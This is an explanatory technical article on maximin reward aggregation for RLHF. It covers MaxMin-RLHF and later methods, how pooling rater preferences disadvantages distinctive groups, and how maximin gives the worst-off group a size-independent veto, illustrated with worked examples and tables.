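# Maximin reward aggregation and the veto it gives the least satisfied rater group

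## What does it mean to combine many raters' preferences into one reward?

Maximin reward aggregation is a way of training a language model on the preferences of people who disagree. The developer sorts the people who judge the model's responses into groups, learns from each group's choices what that group likes, and trains the model to improve its responses for whichever group is least satisfied. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known method of this kind. These methods protect small groups that a majority would otherwise outvote, but they can also let a small group keep the model from giving answers that most people prefer. The debate about them is largely about which groups get that power and whether they should have it.

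### From choices to a trained model

Maximin methods modify reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard procedure for steering a language model towards responses that people like. Chakraborty and colleagues divide RLHF into three steps.

First, the developer trains a general text-predicting model on examples of good responses to produce the reference policy. A policy is the language model seen as a probability distribution that gives every possible response to a prompt some chance of appearing.

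Second, raters compare responses. A rater is a person, or a model standing in for one, who sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better. From many such choices the developer fits a reward model, a learned function that gives each response a number. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

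Here x is the prompt, A and B are the responses, r(x, A) is the reward of A, and exp is the exponential function. If the rewards are equal, the probability of choosing A is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 95 per cent if it is higher by 3. Fitting means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 100 to every reward would not change the predictions.

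Third, the developer trains the policy to earn a high reward without straying far from where it started:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

In this objective, π is the policy in training, π₀ is the reference policy, y is a response drawn from π, and E is the average over prompts x and responses y. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average of the logarithm of π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) over responses drawn from π, and it is zero when the two policies agree. The positive number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from π₀.

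*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the policy that results if training finds the true optimum. Each response's probability under the reference policy is multiplied by exp(r(x, y) / β), and the results are rescaled to sum to one. When β is small, even a slight lead in reward makes the model almost certain to give the higher-reward response.

### Pooling is already a vote

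Standard RLHF fits one reward model to all raters' choices and ignores who made them. This loses little when raters broadly agree, but when they disagree, the fitting procedure resolves the disagreement in a way that people rarely choose deliberately.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical example in which a company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers would rather read about things other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The assistant therefore mentions the grant less, which helps most users slightly and badly hurts those who need the money.

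Suppose high-income students make 80 per cent of the choices and low-income students make 20 per cent. Response A leaves the grant out and response B explains it. High-income students pick A nine times in ten, and low-income students pick B nine times in ten. Response A then wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 per cent of the pooled comparisons, and the best-fitting reward model scores A about 1.05 higher than B. A reward model fitted only to the low-income students' choices would score B about 2.2 higher than A.

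How far that lead shifts the policy towards A depends on β. If the reference policy produces A and B equally often, the trained model answers with A 74 per cent of the time at a β of 1, 89 per cent at 0.5, and more than 99.99 per cent at 0.1. A group that supplies a fifth of the data can thus lose almost all influence over the response, even though the reward model was trained partly on its choices.

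More generally, Chakraborty and colleagues show that the probability a pooled reward model learns is the average of the groups' probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for the finished model. It assumes that each rater's preferences are a linear function of fixed features of the responses, and that users' prompts resemble the training prompts. Under these assumptions, pooled RLHF has the same expected effect on every rater's welfare as a lottery that draws one rater at random for each prompt and follows that rater's choice. The lottery weights each group by its share of the labels, which may be far from its share of the population, so whoever recruits the raters sets the weights.

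A group's share of the data is still only a rough guide to its influence, because pooling averages probabilities, and a probability cannot exceed one however strongly the group feels. If high-income students in the example instead barely cared and chose A 65 per cent of the time, while low-income students chose B 99 per cent of the time, A would still win the pooled comparison with 52.2 per cent. Reward models fitted to each group separately would put A ahead by 0.62 for high-income students and B ahead by 4.60 for low-income students. The average of these rewards, weighted by share, would favour B by 0.42, the opposite of the pooled result. A better fit to the pooled data would not remove this disagreement because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, two populations with different average rewards can produce exactly the same pooled choices.

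With more than two responses, rewards reflect the shares of raters even less directly. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model with enough freedom to score each response separately ranks responses by their Borda count, a score from an eighteenth-century voting rule that gives the average probability that a response beats another one from the set. If 60 per cent of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A, then A beats each rival 60 per cent of the time. B beats A 40 per cent of the time and C every time, so its average is 70 per cent. B therefore gets the higher reward although most raters prefer A, which means that pooling is not simple majority rule either. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists both dissatisfied majorities and erased minorities among the likely failures of pooling.

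According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems discard even more information by replacing the individual choices on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting a reward model. In the Pell Grant example, that would turn 74 per cent support for A into 100 per cent.

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 real raters in Community Alignment, a dataset of human choices between language-model responses. They calculated that some of these people would do worse under pooled RLHF than if a coin flip had decided between the responses. They used fitted preferences and did not train a language model, so the result is better evidence that such people exist than of how much worse off a deployed chatbot leaves them.

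Pooling can also hide a compromise. In an example from *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024), half the population gives responses A, B and C rewards of 1, ½ and 0, and the other half gives them 0, ½ and 1. Every pooled comparison comes out at 50 per cent, so the pooled reward model scores all three responses equally. A random choice among them may pick A or C, which gives half the population nothing, whereas B would give everyone ½. To find B, a developer must know which choices came from the same rater. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per rater is not enough, because a population of indifferent people then looks the same as one split between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per rater can be enough under some assumptions about the structure of preferences.

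### Four rules for combining group rewards

A developer who records which rater made each choice can fit a separate reward model to each rater group, meaning a set of raters who share a known trait or make similar choices. A policy then has one reward per group, which is the average score that the group's reward model gives to the policy's responses. Someone still has to decide how to combine these rewards.

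Averaging multiplies each group's reward by that group's share of the raters and picks the policy with the highest total. Maximin, also called the egalitarian or max-min rule, picks the policy whose lowest group reward is highest. Leximin does the same but breaks ties by comparing the second-lowest rewards, then the third-lowest, and so on. The Nash product multiplies the group rewards together, which favours policies that give every group a reasonably high reward, because one reward near zero makes the product small. This rule requires positive rewards.

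Suppose a developer has to choose among four policies for three groups, with 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the raters.

| Policy | Group 1 (60%) | Group 2 (30%) | Group 3 (10%) | Average by share | Lowest reward | Nash product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 10 | 6 | 1 | 7.9 | 1 | 60 |
| Q | 7 | 8 | 3 | 6.9 | 3 | 168 |
| R | 4 | 8 | 4 | 5.2 | 4 | 128 |
| S | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4.5 | 4 | 120 |

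Averaging picks P, which gives the largest group a high reward and the smallest group almost none. The Nash product picks Q. Maximin ranks R and S equally, since both have a lowest reward of 4. Leximin picks S because its second-lowest reward is 5, while R's is 4.

The result depends on the weights as well as the rule. Zhong and colleagues count every group equally, whatever its size, and an equal-weight average would choose Q (6.0) over P (5.7). They also express three of the rules with one formula, which raises each group's reward to a power α, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/α. At α = 1 this is the ordinary average. As α approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which ranks policies exactly as the Nash product does, and as α falls towards minus infinity it becomes maximin. Lowering α gives low rewards more influence, and a developer can choose any value between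 the ordinary average and maximin.

All of this assumes that a reward of 4 from one group means as much as a reward of 4 from another. Bradley-Terry fitting doesn't guarantee this, because it determines only the differences between rewards within each group.

The philosopher John Rawls's 1971 difference principle led economists to take the maximin criterion seriously, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*.

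### Worst-off groups, minorities and vetoes

Maximin favours the worst-off group regardless of its size, though people often describe it as a rule for protecting minorities. The worst-off group is the one whose reward model gives the current policy the lowest score, while a minority is a group with a small share of the raters or of the data. In the table, Group 3 is a minority under every policy and is worst off under P and Q. Under S it is the best-off group, and the worst-off group is Group 1, which has 60 per cent of the raters. When the model serves a majority worst, maximin directs all its help to that majority and none to a minority that the model already serves well.

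A group has a veto when it can keep the trained model from an output that most raters prefer, regardless of the group's size. Group 1, which makes up 60 per cent of the raters, likes Policy P best, but maximin ranks P last only because Group 3 gives it a reward of 1. P would still rank last if the other two groups each gave it a reward of 1,000.

The other rules also give Group 3 some influence, but they let other groups' gains outweigh its loss. Under the Nash product, P would overtake Q if Group 1's reward for P rose above 28. Under averaging, Group 3's reward for P would have to fall from 1 to below −9 for Q to win. One group's low enough reward can therefore change the result under averaging too, but the smaller the group, the lower its reward has to be, whereas group size makes no difference under maximin.

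## How does MaxMin-RLHF train a model for its least satisfied group?

Chakraborty and colleagues presented MaxMin-RLHF at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024. They also presented a theorem about how a single pooled reward model disadvantages a distinctive group, and experiments on two language models that are small and old by today's standards.

### What pooling costs a distinctive group

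Lemma 1 of Chakraborty and colleagues puts a lower limit on how far a pooled reward model must lie from the reward model that suits one particular group. The lemma assumes that rewards are linear, so that r(x, y) = φ · ψ(x, y), where ψ(x, y) is a list of numbers describing the prompt and response and φ is a list of weights. If φ* holds the weights fitted to everyone's choices, and φᵤ the weights fitted to group u alone, then

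‖φ* − φᵤ‖ ≥ ε · (1 − η(u)) / (4D)

The left side is the distance between the two lists of weights. On the right, η(u) is group u's share of the data, D is the greatest length that ψ can have, and ε measures how distinctive group u is. Groups u and j are the two whose choices differ most, and u is the one further from all the remaining groups. ε is the distance from u to j, minus the largest distance from j to any group other than u. The distance between groups is total variation distance, which for one pair of responses is the difference between two groups' probabilities of choosing A.

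With only two groups, ε is the distance between them. In the Pell Grant example, high-income students chose response A 90 per cent of the time and low-income students chose it 10 per cent of the time, so ε is 0.8. Low-income students supplied a fifth of the data, so their ε(1 − η) is 0.64, which equals the gap between their 10 per cent and the pooled 74 per cent. For high-income students, ε(1 − η) is 0.16.

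The bound grows as a group becomes more unusual and as its share shrinks, though the effect of shrinking levels off because a very small group already has almost no influence. A fall in share from 50 to 20 per cent raises 1 − η from 0.5 to 0.8, while a fall from 2 to 1 per cent raises it only from 0.98 to 0.99.

Chakraborty and colleagues call group u the minority, but in their proof they identify it by its distance from the other groups, regardless of size. Suppose three groups choose A 90, 80 and 10 per cent of the time. The group at 10 per cent is u even if it has 60 per cent of the raters.

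Chakraborty and colleagues published a stronger but false version of Lemma 1 in the conference proceedings. They claimed that the mismatch is at least proportional to the group's average distance from all the groups, weighted by share. This is false because disagreements can cancel out in an average. If three equally large groups choose A 90, 50 and 10 per cent of the time, the pooled probability is 50 per cent, so the middle group has no mismatch even though it disagrees with both of the others. After Rui Yang and Han Zhao pointed out a bug in the proof, Chakraborty and colleagues replaced the bound with the one above, which guarantees nothing about groups in the middle.

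Theorem 1 carries the result over from reward models to policies. Let πᵤ be the policy trained for group u alone, let π_RLHF be the policy trained on the pooled reward, and let Fᵤ(π) be the average reward that group u's model gives to π, minus the KL penalty. Then

Fᵤ(πᵤ) − Fᵤ(π_RLHF) ≥ λ · ε² · (1 − η(u))² / (64 · L · β² · D²)

The left side is the group's regret, the gap between what it gets and the most it could have got from a policy made for it alone, measured after the KL penalty. On the right, λ depends on how varied the responses' features are, and L is one divided by the smallest probability the policies assign to any response.

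The theorem as printed has ε(1 − η(u)) without the squares. The step before it in the proof squares the distance between the reward models, so only the weaker bound above follows. The proof also omits the factor that makes each policy's probabilities sum to one. The general conclusion still holds despite both errors, by a simpler argument. With a KL penalty, each reward function has exactly one best policy. If the pooled reward model spaces the responses differently from group u's model, its best policy differs from group u's and must be worse for that group.

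However, the bound is almost useless for measuring how much the group loses. A language model gives any particular long response a tiny probability, so L is enormous and the bound's right side is close to zero.

The theorem that Chakraborty and colleagues call an impossibility result is quite narrow. It compares pooled training with a policy made for one group alone. When groups want different things, any single policy falls short of that standard for at least one group, including the single policy that maximin produces. The theorem is a reason to distrust pooling, but it doesn't show whether maximin does better.

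Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) later reached a similar result in a different way in *MiCRo*. They proved that when raters fall into groups with different preferences, any single Bradley-Terry reward model, however flexible, has a minimum prediction error. This minimum rises with the spread between the groups' average choice probabilities. The proof assumes that every group supplies at least a fixed share of the choices on every prompt. The error is a total over all raters, so the result doesn't identify which group bears it.

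### Sorting raters into groups

A developer who knows each rater's group can fit the group reward models directly. When the groups are unknown, Chakraborty and colleagues use expectation-maximisation, a general statistical method that alternates between guessing hidden facts and fitting a model to the guesses. The developer must choose the number of groups beforehand.

1. Start with one pretrained reward model for each group.
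2. For each rater, work out how probable each reward model makes that rater's choices, by multiplying together the Bradley-Terry probabilities of all of them. Assign the rater to the reward model with the highest product.
3. Refit each reward model to the choices of the raters now assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the reward models and assignments settle.

Suppose a rater has made three choices. Reward model 1 gives those choices probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8, and reward model 2 gives them 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. The products are 0.336 and 0.162, so the rater joins group 1, even though reward model 2 gives two of the three choices a higher probability. One choice to which a model gives a very low probability can outweigh several that it predicts well.

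MaxMin-RLHF assigns each rater to a single group for all prompts, even if the rater agrees with one group about cooking and another about politics. Shen and colleagues object to fixed mixtures of this kind. In their method, the weight of each reward model depends on the prompt, but they use it to adapt responses to individual users, not to train one policy for everybody.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the sorting on 60 simulated raters who each followed one of two opposite instructions, and after the fourth round every rater was in the right group. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case, with 60 simulated raters who each preferred concise, detailed or technical answers but followed that preference only 80 to 85 per cent of the time. They also used a different method, grouping raters by the wording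 and length of the responses they preferred. The resulting groups partially matched the true ones, scoring 0.443 on an index where 1 is perfect and random grouping scores about 0.

Separate reward models still helped, raising accuracy in predicting choices from 46.9 to 67.9 per cent overall and improving it for each of the three groups. But the single reward model was an easy baseline to beat, since it did worse than a coin flip. And 20 raters shared each taste, so the result concerns conflicting tastes more than small groups, although Gopinadh and colleagues label two of the groups minorities. They also trained only reward models, not a policy.

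### Training for the lowest reward

Once each group has a reward model, MaxMin-RLHF looks for the policy π that solves

maximise over π: (minimum over u of E[rᵤ(x, y)]) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here rᵤ is the reward from group u's model, and the other symbols are those of the standard RLHF objective. The KL penalty is the same for every group, so it has no effect on which group is worst off. Chakraborty and colleagues approach the solution in small steps:

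1. Let every group's reward model score the current policy's responses, and average each group's scores over the prompts.
2. Find the group with the lowest average.
3. Adjust the policy slightly to raise that group's reward minus the KL penalty, using proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.
4. Repeat for a set number of rounds.

Suppose beginners and experts start with rewards of 2.0 and 1.2, and each update adds 0.3 to the reward of the group it is for and subtracts 0.2 from the other's. The experts are worse off, so the first two updates are for them, which brings the beginners to 1.6 and the experts to 1.8. The beginners are now worse off, so the next update is for them and brings the rewards to 1.9 and 1.6. After that, the updates alternate between the groups, and both rewards rise gradually until an update lowers one group's reward as much as it raises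 the other's.

Each group's share of the updates in that final phase acts roughly as a weight on its reward. Training determines these shares, and a group whose reward is never the lowest gets no updates, even if it contains 90% of the raters.

The lowest of several rewards equals their lowest possible weighted average. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore connect their method with distributionally robust optimisation, a family of techniques that prepare a model for the least favourable mix of data. Step 2 compares the fitted rewards without first putting them on a common scale.

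### The experiments of 2024

The smaller of the two language experiments used the 2019 model GPT-2 and the IMDb collection of film reviews. Chakraborty and colleagues created two artificial groups. The majority, with 80 per cent of the data, preferred whichever of two continuations of a review a sentiment classifier rated more positive. The minority, with the other 20 per cent, preferred the shorter one. Training on one pooled reward produced very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short.

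The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model from 2023 with seven billion parameters. GPT-4 simulated the raters, following a written instruction for each group. In dataset P1, group A wanted answers that an elementary school student could easily understand, and group B wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. In P2, group A wanted concise answers and group B very informative ones. In P3, group A wanted friendly and funny answers and group B unfriendly ones. Each group had 40 raters, 30 for training and 10 for testing.

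Chakraborty and colleagues first fitted a single reward model to the P1 choices and varied the ratio of majority to minority raters. With equal numbers, the model predicted 66.8 per cent of the majority's choices and 70.4 per cent of the minority's. Its accuracy for the minority fell to 48.8 per cent at two to one and 42.0 per cent at ten to one, which is clearly worse than guessing. Accuracy for the majority stayed between 71.6 and 72.8 per cent at every unequal ratio. Most of the minority's loss had already occurred at two to one. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and a modest majority is enough to decide that on most pairs where the groups disagree.

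They then trained policies and compared each one with the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. GPT-4 judged which response suited each group better. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the trained policy won.

| Training | P1, group A | P1, group B | P2, group A | P2, group B | P3, group A | P3, group B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
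| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 52.6 |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.8 | 44.0 | 55.6 | 51.7 | 55.6 | 48.9 |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.8 | 48.0 | 52.1 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 46.7 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1 | 45.1 | 54.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

Group B's gain looks large compared with single-reward training at ten to one. On P1, its figure rises from 45.1 to 60.0 per cent, a relative gain of 33 per cent, which matches the improvement for minority groups in Chakraborty and colleagues' abstract. The relative gains on P2 and P3 are 22 and 23 per cent.

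However, this comparison seems to change two things at once. Chakraborty and colleagues learned the two reward models from 60 training raters, whom they describe as evenly divided between the groups. The closest match for MaxMin-RLHF is therefore single-reward training at 1:1. Against that baseline, group B gains 8.0 percentage points on P1, 2.0 on P2 and 2.9 on P3. If each of the 50 prompts yields one win or loss, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 7 points, so these differences could easily be noise. MaxMin-RLHF does beat the 1:1 baseline for all six groups, which is weak evidence in its favour.

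### Why these results say little about a veto

A veto matters only when pleasing one group makes the result worse for the others, and the film-review experiment had no such conflict. The majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about sentiment, so a short, glowing review was close to ideal for both. Chakraborty and colleagues also ran a demonstration that didn't involve language, in which a vehicle delivers goods to two groups on a simple grid, and a single route could again serve everyone.

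The instructions for the simulated raters conflict, since an answer can't be easy for a schoolchild and also intelligible only to a PhD student. Yet MaxMin-RLHF won more than half of its comparisons for both groups on every dataset, probably because the opponent was always the original Tulu2-7B. Training can improve an answer in ways that both groups prefer. This raises both win rates, but they don't measure how far the policy is from what each group wanted.

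Measuring how much group A loses under MaxMin-RLHF would require a comparison with a policy trained for group A alone. The closest policy in the table is the one trained on a single reward at ten to one, where group A's raters supplied almost all the choices. That policy should please group A at least as well as a compromise does, but on P1 its win rate for group A was 55.1 per cent, against 57.5 for MaxMin-RLHF. MaxMin-RLHF also had the higher win rate for group A on P2 and P3. Noise, or errors in the reward models, must have been at least as large as any loss from compromise, so the experiment could hardly have detected a veto if there was one.

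If the raters were evenly divided, there was also no majority for a small group to overrule. The groups certainly existed, since every simulated rater followed one of two instructions and Chakraborty and colleagues specified two reward models. People recruited to judge real responses have no such instructions, and a developer may find no clear division among them.

### What later work has tested

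In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) used the film reviews again, varied the size of the minority, and found that MaxMin-RLHF served it worse as its share of the data fell. A reward model fitted only to a small group's choices has little data to learn from. They kept the maximin objective but had all the groups' reward models share one layer, trained on everyone's choices, with only the last part separate for each group.

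Another experiment used a task in which the groups' preferences conflict. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved school mathematics problems, and both groups' scores gave correctness a 20 per cent weight. The other 80 per cent was brevity for the majority and step-by-step explanation for the minority, so no solution can score very well with both groups. This makes the task better than the film reviews for studying a veto, but the main comparisons measure only the minority's satisfaction. They show how well each method protects the minority, but not how much it reduces the majority's satisfaction.

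MaxMin-RLHF was introduced without an estimate of how much data it needs, which Mukherjee and colleagues later supplied. Some of the data is needed to identify the worst-off group correctly. This amount grows as 1/Δ⁴, where Δ measures how much the worst-off group's ideal policy differs in entropy from the other groups' ideal policies. Entropy is how evenly a policy spreads its probability over responses. Halving Δ multiplies this amount by sixteen.

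The derivation depends on a lemma that the worst-off group is always the one whose ideal policy has the highest entropy. This cannot hold for arbitrary reward models, because adding 100 to all of one group's rewards leaves its ideal policy unchanged but can stop that group from being the worst off. The lemma can hold only if something else already puts the groups' rewards on a common scale.

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, used survey opinions instead of invented tastes. They took 2,554 questions from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys and treated each country as a group. The model, Gemma-2B, had to predict how a typical group would divide its support among the possible answers, or to rank the answers. A second model estimated each country's opinions from examples of its survey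 data, and the country's reward measured how close Gemma-2B's prediction came to that estimate. Because countries disagree, no prediction can match all of them.

In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) extended the comparison to three models with 0.6 billion to 3 billion parameters and added a survey of demographic groups in the United States. They compared training each model on the average of the groups' rewards, on the lowest reward, and on an adaptive mixture. The average counted every group equally, regardless of population. The adaptive mixture gives more weight to groups with low recent rewards but never gives any group zero weight. A group whose recent reward is 0.1 lower than another's, on a scale from 0 to 1, gets about 2.7 times the weight.

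Srewa and colleagues take the lowest group reward separately for each answer, whereas Chakraborty and colleagues, in MaxMin-RLHF, average each group's rewards over all prompts and then take the lowest average. Suppose group X gives two answers rewards of 1 and 5, and group Y gives them 4 and 0. The averages are 3 and 2, so MaxMin-RLHF would train for group Y. Taking the minimum for each answer would instead use group X's reward for the first answer and group Y's for the second. A group with a high average reward can therefore still lower the reward for any single answer it dislikes.

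On the country survey, training on the minimum gave a lower average score than the adaptive mixture for all three models, and a lower score for the worst-off country. The second result is odd because the minimum is meant to raise the lowest score. Srewa and colleagues blame learning from one group at a time and discarding the information in the other groups' rewards, and they make the same criticism of MaxMin-RLHF. Another likely cause is that they trained on the minimum for each answer but identified the worst-off country by its average over all questions. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against the answer-by-answer minimum than against the rule of Chakraborty and colleagues.

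The results on the American survey were more mixed. When the smallest model predicted how opinion would divide, training on the minimum gave a higher average than the adaptive mixture, 0.823 against 0.780. When Llama-3.2-3B ranked the answers, training on the minimum gave the worst-off group a slightly higher score, 0.294 against 0.285, but lowered the average over all groups to 0.434, against 0.499 for the adaptive mixture. The loss in the average was about seven times the worst-off group's gain, and the 2024 experiments could not measure such a loss.

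## In what sense does the worst-off group hold a veto?

Suppose that 95 per cent of the raters form one group and 5 per cent form another, and that the model can answer a prompt with response A, B or C. The majority gives A a reward of 1, B a reward of 0 and C a reward of 0.6. The minority gives A a reward of 0, B a reward of 1 and C a reward of 0.6. For now, there is no KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

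Averaging picks A, which scores 0.95, while C scores 0.6 and B scores 0.05. Maximin picks C, whose lowest reward is 0.6, because A and B each leave one group with 0. Mixing the responses can't raise the lowest reward further. If the policy gives A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, the majority gets a + 0.6c and the minority gets b + 0.6c. The two rewards add up to a + b + 1.2c, which is at most 1.2. At least one group therefore gets 0.6 or less, and both get 0.6 only if the policy always gives C.

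The sizes of the groups don't affect maximin's choice. If the minority made up only 0.1 per cent of the raters, A would have the higher average, 0.999 to 0.6, but maximin would still pick C.

The minority can block A, but it can't obtain its favourite, B, because the majority blocks B in the same way. The minority's power also depends on the other responses available. If both groups gave C a reward of only 0.4, the best policy would be a coin toss between A and B, which gives each group 0.5 on average. The minority would then block A half the time instead of always.

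### What a group can block

Let v be the highest level that all the groups' rewards can reach at once, which is 0.6 in the original example. Since some policy gives every group at least v, maximin never chooses a policy that gives any group less. Each group can therefore block every policy that gives it less than v, however much the other groups would gain. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) treats maximin similarly, as a search for a policy whose rewards all reach a chosen level. It proves that if this level is close to v, the lowest reward of the resulting policy is close to v too. Its version of v takes the KL penalty into account.

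*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses a measure of blocking power from the economist Hervé Moulin. A coalition's veto power is the largest share of the options that it can force a rule to exclude, even if everyone else has the opposite preferences. Moulin proved that if the rule must always leave at least one option, this share can't exceed the coalition's share of the voters. A coalition of 5 per cent of the voters could exclude at most 5 of 100 options.

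Maximin can let a group of 5 per cent rule out almost half of the possible responses. Suppose the model must choose one of 100 responses, and the small group and the majority each give their favourite a reward of 100, their second choice 99, and so on down to 1. Each group then gives 51 of the responses a reward of at least 50. Two sets of 51 out of 100 must overlap, so at least one response gets 50 or more from both groups. Maximin therefore excludes the 49 responses that the small group likes least, whatever the majority thinks of them.

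This doesn't contradict Moulin's limit, which applies when every coalition of the same size has the same power. If any 5 per cent of the raters could exclude 49 responses, different coalitions could together exclude everything. Maximin avoids this because it treats groups alike, rather than individual raters. Only raters whom the developer has put in a group of their own have this power, so who holds it depends on how the developer draws the groups.

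### Weights that ignore group size

For any set of rewards, maximin produces the same policy as maximizing some weighted sum of the groups' rewards. The weights show how much each group counts. In *MPO*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) derived these weights for training with a KL penalty. Their method, Mixing Preference Optimization (MPO), builds a maximin policy from existing models, each trained for one group.

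Because the lowest reward is also the lowest possible weighted average, maximin is like a game in which the developer picks a policy to make the weighted average high, and an imaginary opponent picks the weights to make it low. Let λ₁ to λₖ be the weights of k groups, which are never negative and sum to one, and let

F(π, λ) = λ₁E[r₁(x, y)] + … + λₖE[rₖ(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

In the maximin problem, the opponent picks the weights after seeing the policy. Sion's minimax theorem, a mathematical result from 1958, implies that the order makes no difference:

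max over π of (min over λ of F) = min over λ of (max over π of F)

The theorem applies because F is linear in the weights and concave in the policy, so a mixture of two policies never scores less than the corresponding average of their scores. On the right-hand side, the opponent picks the weights first, and the developer then faces an ordinary RLHF problem with one combined reward. The opponent does best by picking the weights that minimize the developer's best attainable score.

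The table shows the opponent's options in the example without a KL penalty.

| Minority's weight | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Best response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.6 | A |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | A |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | A or C |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | C |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | B or C |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | B |

The opponent can lower the best score to 0.6 but no further, and any minority weight from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers it that far. Averaging would give the minority a weight of 0.05, its share of the raters. Maximin therefore gives the minority at least eight times the weight that averaging would, or at least 400 times if the minority makes up only 0.1 per cent of the raters.

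Although maximin is equivalent to a weighted sum, the worst-off group can still hold a veto because the weights change whenever the rewards do. With fixed weights, one group's gains can outweigh another's losses. Suppose the majority gave A 1.4 instead of 1. With fixed weights of 0.5 each, A would now beat C by 0.7 to 0.6. Maximin would still choose C, but the range of minority weights that support this choice would shrink to between about 0.57 and 0.6, so the majority's higher reward for A would lower the majority's own weight.

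Wang and colleagues also show what the resulting policy looks like when there is a KL penalty. If πᵢ is the policy trained for group i alone, the maximin policy is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₁(y | x)^λ₁ × … × πₖ(y | x)^λₖ

The sign ∝ means that the products still need rescaling to sum to one. The formula is a weighted geometric mean of the groups' own policies. It holds because each group's own policy multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by exp(rᵢ/β), so raising these policies to their weights and multiplying them adds up the weighted rewards in the exponent. Xiong and Singh credit Shi and colleagues (2024) with the same formula for weights fixed in advance. The maximin formula does not include the groups' shares of the raters, so a group's size can matter only indirectly, for example if it is too small to supply enough data for an accurate reward model.

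Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equally often and β is 0.1. The majority's policy then gives A 98.2 per cent of the time, C 1.8 per cent and B less than 0.01 per cent. The minority's policy is the same with A and B swapped. By symmetry each group has a weight of 0.5, and the geometric mean of the two policies gives C 58 per cent of the time and A and B 21 per cent each. An ordinary average would leave C at 1.8 per cent. A geometric mean is small when either factor is close to zero, so a response that either group's policy almost never gives loses most of its probability.

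### Groups with no weight

A group can also have a weight of zero. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) analyses this for criteria such as helpfulness and safety, but the same mathematics applies to groups. At the solution, all groups with positive weight have equal rewards, and groups with zero weight have rewards at least as high. Removing a zero-weight group would not change the policy.

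Suppose that in the example without a KL penalty, 5 per cent of raters like A best, 5 per cent like B best, and a third group contains the other 90 per cent. The two small groups have the same rewards as before, and the large group gives A, B and C rewards of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. Maximin still picks C, which gives the small groups 0.6 each and the large group 0.8. The large group would prefer A, but its weight is zero because it is better off than the others. It still has a potential veto, because if its reward for C fell below 0.6, it would become the worst-off group and its rewards would affect the choice.

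In Xiong and Singh's algorithm, a group's weight falls as the group becomes satisfied. In each round, the algorithm trains on a weighted sum of rewards, measures how far each reward falls short of the target, and uses the shortfalls to set new weights. If the target is 0.6 and three groups have rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, the shortfalls are 0, 0.1 and 0.3, which give weights of 0, 0.25 and 0.75. The algorithm then averages these weights with those from earlier rounds.

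### The weights MPO found

MaxMin-RLHF doesn't state its weights, whereas MPO calculates them directly. MPO starts with equal weights and draws responses from the reference policy. It then shifts weight from groups whose own policies agree well with the combined policy to groups whose policies agree less. This needs no further reinforcement learning.

Wang and colleagues tried this on the film-review task with LLaMA 3.2-3B. They trained one policy to write positive reviews and another to write short ones. The weights settled at 0.386 for sentiment and 0.614 for brevity. They also tested six evenly spaced sentiment weights from 0 to 1, and none achieved a better maximin score. In the 2024 version of this task, raters who cared about sentiment supplied 80 per cent of the data, so averaging by share of data would have given sentiment a weight of 0.8, about twice what MPO gave it.

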